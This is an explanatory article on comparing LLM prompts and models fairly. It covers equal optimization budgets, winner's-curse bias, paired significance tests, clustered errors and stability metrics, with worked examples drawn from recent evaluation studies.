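The best score a team finds for a model depends on how many prompts it tries. Suppose a team tries all five prompts with model B and finds one that scores 76, but tries only one random prompt with model A, for which the average score is 73. The team would probably choose B, even though A's best prompt scores 15 points higher than B's.

Published comparisons can favor a model by optimizing its prompt but not the prompts of the others. Aali and colleagues raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 65.4% to 78.8% on an instruction-following test by optimizing its prompt, then noted that it approached GPT-4o's leaderboard score of 81.7%. The comparison shows how much prompt optimization can help a small model, but GPT-4o's prompt wasn't optimized in the same way. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into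 numbers for search, where contributors can supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings.

Making the budgets equal requires a unit of measurement. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) counts one unit each time the program scores a candidate prompt on the whole validation set. It accounts separately for the training questions that guide the search and the model calls that write new candidates, so two searches with the same number of units can cost very different amounts. The same money also pays for many more candidates with a cheap model than with an expensive one. A fair report would give the number of candidates, the number of questions used to compare them and the total cost for each model.

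Even with equal search budgets, the best prompt's score usually overstates its true accuracy, because the search selects prompts partly by luck. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors on 100 questions, the best will score about 77% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new questions.

Which prompt ranks first can be as uncertain as its score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of test conditions, even with 200 examples.

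Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers should evaluate the whole search procedure instead of the prompt that happened to win. For a given budget, they ask how well the prompt returned by the search would do, on average, on new questions. Plotting this against the budget would show, for example, that one model does better after ten candidates and another after a hundred. Their method, SIREN, begins when the search is over:

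1. The program freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside questions that the search didn't use.
2. It splits these questions into two parts.
3. It scores the shortlist on the first part and gives the better prompts more weight.
4. It applies those weights to the prompts' scores on the second part.
5. It repeats this with different splits and averages the results.

The program then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, without rerunning the search. In tests with eleven open models, the winner's score could be too optimistic and change whether a tuned prompt looked better than the default.

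In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues weight each prompt in proportion to the exponential of its accuracy. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, even very different prompts get similar weights. If two prompts score 0.90 and 0.60 on both parts, their weights are 57% and 43%, and the reported score is 0.77. A designer who used the better prompt would get 0.90. Some of the difference between SIREN and ordinary reporting may therefore come from averaging in weaker prompts rather than from correcting for luck. The method has a setting that concentrates the weight on the best prompts, which would better match what most designers do.

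### Selecting a prompt for stability

A designer can also look for a prompt that stays reliable when colleagues edit it. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measure this with the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when the prompt is paraphrased. Their optimizer looks for failures, asks a language model to write new prompts that might fix them, and keeps the candidate with the highest value of

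```
0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate
```

Compared with optimizing accuracy alone, this gave a lower flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three tasks based on medical records, but it also gave lower accuracy in seven. The most extreme case was Llama-4 Maverick on the task of deciding whether a patient's chart supported an instruction. Its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%.

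That is a clear success under the formula, even though the task has only two possible answers. A prompt that made the model say "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero but would be useless. It might be safer to set a minimum accuracy and then choose the most stable prompt that meets it. The experiment also used only 50 examples and three paraphrases per prompt, and it apparently tested the final prompts on the same examples that guided the search.

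*Prompt Stability Matters* (2025) uses *stability* in another sense, to mean consistent replies from repeated runs of exactly the same prompt. A prompt could be stable in this sense and still fail when reworded, so a report should state which kind of stability it measured.

### Reasoning and other settings

Models can also differ in settings outside the prompt. Tummalapenta and Addanki used one prompt template for all five models in EnterpriseMem-Bench, but OpenAI's models reasoned by default and Anthropic's didn't. So they tested the Claude models with reasoning off and on, using the last two turns of history each time.

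| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

With the default settings, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 27.7 points. Switching on reasoning reduced the lead to 8.8 points. It also moved Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 mini, and Opus 4.6 ahead of Sonnet 4.6. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but gains of 15 to 19 points over 1,400 questions are too large to be due to chance.

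Some of the gain may come from cleaner replies. The benchmark counts an explanation before the query as an error, and with reasoning on, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never put one there.

Matching reasoning settings exactly is harder than turning reasoning on for all the models. Sonnet 4.5 had a reasoning budget of 5,000 tokens, the other two Claude models ran at medium effort and adapted their reasoning to the question, and the GPT models used their defaults. These settings have no common scale, so a fairer comparison would plot each model's accuracy against its cost or response time at several settings. Someone choosing a model for a graph search also needs those figures, because a few seconds' delay per call adds up over dozens of calls.

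## How to test whether a prompt change made the difference

Testing two versions of a prompt on the same model with the same settings avoids most of the difficulties of comparing models. A designer still has to make sure that the versions differ only in the intended way and that the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce.

### Changing one thing

Take a designer who wants to know whether the relation-selection prompt should show the last hop of the path. The two versions could look like this:

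```
Prompt A
Question: Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?
Previous hop: none shown
Current entity: Warsaw
Candidate relations: capital of; located on river; population; twin city

Prompt B
Question: Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?
Previous hop: Marie Curie -> place of birth -> Warsaw
Current entity: Warsaw
Candidate relations: capital of; located on river; population; twin city
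```

Prompt A keeps the history field but fills it with a neutral marker, as Shan and Luo did, so its layout matches prompt B's. If B also had a new instruction, the designer couldn't tell which change had raised the score. Testing two changes takes four prompts: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. The prompt with both is needed because changes can interfere with each other. In Tian and colleagues' tests, three choices each helped ChatGPT on their own but slightly lowered its score when combined.

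Prompt B is also a few words longer, which hardly matters here, but when the added text is a long conversation, its length might explain the result. Testing a third version with neutral text of the same length shows whether length or content made the difference, as Li and colleagues did with length-matched replies. Ordinary sentences make better filler than blanks, because blanks by themselves lowered accuracy in Liu's experiments.

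The order of the candidate relations can favor one prompt by chance, so the program should shuffle them for each question and use the same order in both prompts. If the finished system will rank the relations by relevance, the test should use that ranking instead.

### Running both versions fairly

Both prompts need the same questions, reference answers, search limits, parser, model version and reasoning settings. Length limits are easy to overlook because only the longer prompt may exceed them. Shan and Luo had to raise the limit for one of their full-history runs, and a cleaner test would have used the higher limit for every version. With a commercial service, the program should alternate between the two prompts instead of running all of one first, since the provider may change the model or its servers between runs.

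The designer should settle the parser before looking at the scores. If the parser later needs repair, the program should rescore both prompts with the repaired version. The log should list replies the parser could not read separately from wrong answers.

If a request gets no reply because of a server fault, it is reasonable to treat it as missing data rather than a failure, as Li and colleagues did with incomplete requests, as long as neither prompt caused the fault. If some of B's prompts are too long for the model, dropping those questions would hide a real disadvantage of B.

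The log should also record tokens, calls and money spent. Running time is less reliable because it depends on the machine and on interruptions. On WebQSP, Shan and Luo's 9B run with one visible hop used fewer input tokens than the full-history run but took slightly longer (3.10 hours versus 2.96).

### Is a two-point gain real?

Suppose the designer tests both prompts on 1,000 questions, and A gets 62% right and B 64%. The standard error of the difference measures how much it would typically vary if someone drew new questions. If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, it would be

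```
sqrt( 0.62 × 0.38 / 1000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1000 ) = 0.0216
```

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a difference of 2 points plus or minus 4.2. B could be anywhere from about two points worse to about six points better.

But both prompts answered the same questions, so the designer can compare them one question at a time.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
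| A right | 590 | 30 |
| A wrong | 50 | 330 |

On 920 questions the prompts got the same result, so only the other 80 help to decide between them. Score each question +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.02, and its standard error is

```
sqrt( ((50 + 30) / 1000 − 0.02²) / 1000 ) = 0.0089
```

The paired interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which excludes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever practicable because it makes the estimate more precise without extra model calls. It works especially well for two versions of one prompt, since the same questions tend to be hard for the model under both. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

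McNemar's test asks whether the 80 disagreements could plausibly be coin flips:

```
(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0
```

This gives a p of about .025, so two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.5% of the time. A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts before squaring it, and gives a p of about .034. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for such comparisons, uses the cautious version when there are many disagreements. The designer should choose a version before seeing the result.

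McNemar's test needs answers that are simply right or wrong. For answer-set F1, a paired bootstrap resamples the questions many times and recalculates the average difference each time. In Shan and Luo's CWQ results for the 9B model, F1 with no history was 0.287 ± 0.014. If the interval for full history was equally wide, treating the runs as separate samples would give a difference of 0.013 ± 0.020. The paired interval was about ±0.011, narrow enough to exclude zero. A sign test can miss such a difference because it counts a change from 0.50 to 0.51 as much as one from 0 to 1.

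### How many questions are enough?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-question difference / (difference)²
```

In the running example, the variance is about 0.08, so reliably detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,560 questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance of detecting that gain is about 61%. Detecting a true gain of 1 point would take more than 6,000 questions if the prompts still disagreed on 8% of them.

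In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation contains an arithmetic error, because with the stated variances and correlation, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, and the formula gives about 730 questions. The larger number is still a sensible target, because many prompt changes have effects smaller than 3 points.

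A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two prompts are equally good. To claim that a shorter prompt does as well as a longer one, the designer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits before its comparisons, and *M-GATE* (2026) uses a margin of 5% of the scale to compare temperature settings. In Shan and Luo's CWQ runs, showing two hops instead of the full path changed the 9B model's F1 by 0.003, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.010. A designer who had chosen a margin of 0.02 could conclude that the two prompts are equivalent in that system.

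### Repeated runs

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating a prompt exactly gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these outputs may have differed only in wording, since they shared most of their words.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between runs to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts the server handles together. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Everything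 the model wrote after that word could then differ too.

One study ran four small models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24 but only 1 point on MATH500. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation, but users of a commercial service usually can't choose the precision. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that names batching as a main reason why hosted models vary. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE*.

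Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can also change what the test measures. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At the normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above 1/2 and scores 75%. A designer should test at the temperature the finished system will use.

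A simple way to measure the noise is to run prompt A twice and compare the results. If the two runs disagree on 40 of the 1,000 questions, rerunning alone could account for roughly half of the 80 disagreements between A and B. If the program finds a significant difference between the two runs of A, something in the setup probably changed between them.

Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the example, running each prompt four times on every question would narrow the interval from plus or minus 1.7 points to 1.4. Using the same number of calls on 4,000 different questions would narrow it to 0.9. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern when estimating accuracy on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6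 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the calls on new questions until they ran out, then on new wordings. Repeats are most useful when the supply of questions is small.

### What the interval doesn't cover

The interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on that larger population. For someone who cares only about these 1,000 questions, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Most designers want the prompt to work on new questions, so they need the wider interval, which also accounts for sampling.

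The interval also applies to only one template. A hop that helps after "Previous hop:" might not help in a prompt with different wording. The designer can check by writing several equivalent templates and testing each with and without the hop. Suppose the gains in five templates are 4, 1, 3, −1 and 3 points. The average is still 2, but its 95% interval, calculated from the variation between templates, runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. The designer can reduce this uncertainty by testing more templates, but can't remove it by adding questions. A team that has already settled on one template doesn't need to test others.

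If an LLM judge marks the answers, the choice of judge adds error of the same kind. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In that analysis and another on political ideology, standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53–70% too small.

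### More than one comparison

A p-value of .025 is less impressive if it is the best of ten. When ten changes have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below .05 is

```
1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40
```

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .005 here. Prompt B doesn't meet it. Holm's method applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value and looser ones to the rest, so it accepts every result that Bonferroni accepts. If B's p-value is the smallest of the ten, B fails this test too. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false findings among the accepted results. It suits an early search for promising changes, when a later test will catch the mistakes.

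The number of comparisons has to include those the designer made but didn't report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models with published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o on 14,042 questions. Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers because only the overall scores were public. A paired test might have found some of those three gaps significant.

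The same correction weakens the case against full path history. Shan and Luo compared three shorter histories with the full path on each of two datasets, making six comparisons for the 9B model. The intervals for their two clearest gains imply p-values of about .02, and neither meets the Bonferroni threshold of about .008 for six comparisons. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because the comparisons overlap. Still, a new test comparing one hop of history with the full path would be more convincing than any correction.

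### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The highest score among several prompts tends to overstate how good that prompt is, even on a large test. If you test ten equally good prompts, each on a separate sample of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 2.4 points.

The bias is smaller when all ten prompts answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores alike. If each pair of prompts disagrees on 8% of the questions, the winner's score is about one point too high, which would still be half of prompt B's apparent gain.

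To avoid overstating a prompt's score, researchers can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. On mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing and reporting on the same questions gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, than choosing on one half and reporting on the other.

The bias can be far larger when an automatic search repeatedly uses the same small set of questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers then scored the instructions on 600 questions that the search never used. When the search used 16 questions to choose, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score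 on the 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

A search that starts from a good prompt can appear to improve it when it hasn't. In searches with Qwen3.5-4B that started from an instruction that already worked well, accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, based on the 16 questions used to choose the prompt. On the 600 unused questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. These figures are averages of only four runs per task, but the apparent gains were also much too large in four further runs.

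Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions. Doing so removed the average bias, but a single estimate was typically still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many real gains. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The two sets of questions should also cover different topics, because a search can copy answers from its training questions into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, optimized the instructions of an agent that writes reports with citations, and kept each topic in only one set. The average reward rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt, but only from 0.70 to 0.78 on 500 tasks about new topics.

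Lumer and colleagues conclude that so much of the gain disappeared because they had chosen the best of a few prompts using only 24 tasks and a noisy judge. Memorized answers made up nearly half of the winning prompt, but they don't seem to explain the loss, because they earned no extra reward even on the training questions they came from. For structured data, the equivalent precaution is to keep all questions about one entity in the same set, or all questions about one database if the system will have to work with new databases.

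A reporting set also loses value if the designer sees the result, revises the prompt and tests it on the same questions again, because those questions become part of the search for a better prompt.

### Turns of one conversation

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Turns in one conversation are not, because a mistake in the second answer can spoil the third and fourth. Five wrong answers may then reflect a single error. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and Miller gives a standard error that allows for them:

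```
SE = (1/n) × sqrt( sum over conversations of S² )
```

Here n is the total number of turns. Each turn's deviation is the difference between the two prompts' scores on that turn, minus the average difference. S is the sum of the deviations in one conversation. If the deviations within a conversation tend to have the same sign, S is far from zero and the standard error is larger.

Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 200 conversations of five turns each, and the differences within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then grows by a factor of about 1.5, and the interval for B's gain becomes −0.6 to 4.6 points. This interval includes zero, so the gain is no longer significant, and McNemar's p-value of .025 is not valid.

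In real tests the adjustment can be even larger. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one for scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading test it was only 10% larger, so the effect has to be measured for each dataset.

The bootstrap also works with clusters. The program draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, and calculates the difference between the prompts over all the turns in those conversations. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Li and colleagues resampled whole conversations in their test of replacing single replies. Paraphrases of one question, or repeated runs of it, also need to be resampled as a group.

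The right cluster depends on what the designer wants to conclude. EnterpriseMem-Bench has 300 sessions, which may be enough to compare two prompts on its three databases. But three databases are too few to show how well the result would carry over to other databases.

### Searches with many steps

In a graph search, a prompt change can affect one early choice and, through it, every later prompt. If prompt A leads the model from Warsaw to the Vistula and prompt B leads it to a twin city, the next prompts in the two searches contain different entities and relations. Any later difference between the searches is partly a result of that first choice.

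The unit of analysis should be the question rather than the model call. Shan and Luo's full-history run on CWQ used about 39 calls per question. If all the calls for a question went right or wrong together, treating them as independent would make the standard error about six times too small.

A complete run of each prompt shows which one gives better results in the finished system, but not whether the model chose relations better. To isolate the choice itself, the designer can freeze the search:

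1. The program runs complete searches with both prompts and saves the situations they reach, each with its question, path, current entity and relations.
2. It selects a sample of these situations from both sets of runs and labels the relations that lead toward a correct answer.
3. It presents each situation to the model twice, once with prompt A and once with prompt B.
4. It compares how often the model chooses a correct relation, treating all situations from one question as a cluster.

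The sample should come from both sets of runs because the two prompts lead to different kinds of situations. A sample drawn only from A's searches would leave out the situations that only B reaches, including those caused by B's earlier mistakes. The same method works for conversations, using saved histories instead of saved paths.

The two tests can disagree. If prompt B chooses better relations in the frozen situations but the complete search scores no higher, the search should be examined next, for example for a limit that discards good paths. If B scores higher only in the complete search, the advantage may come from stopping earlier or making more calls, and a simple change to the controller might give prompt A the same gain.
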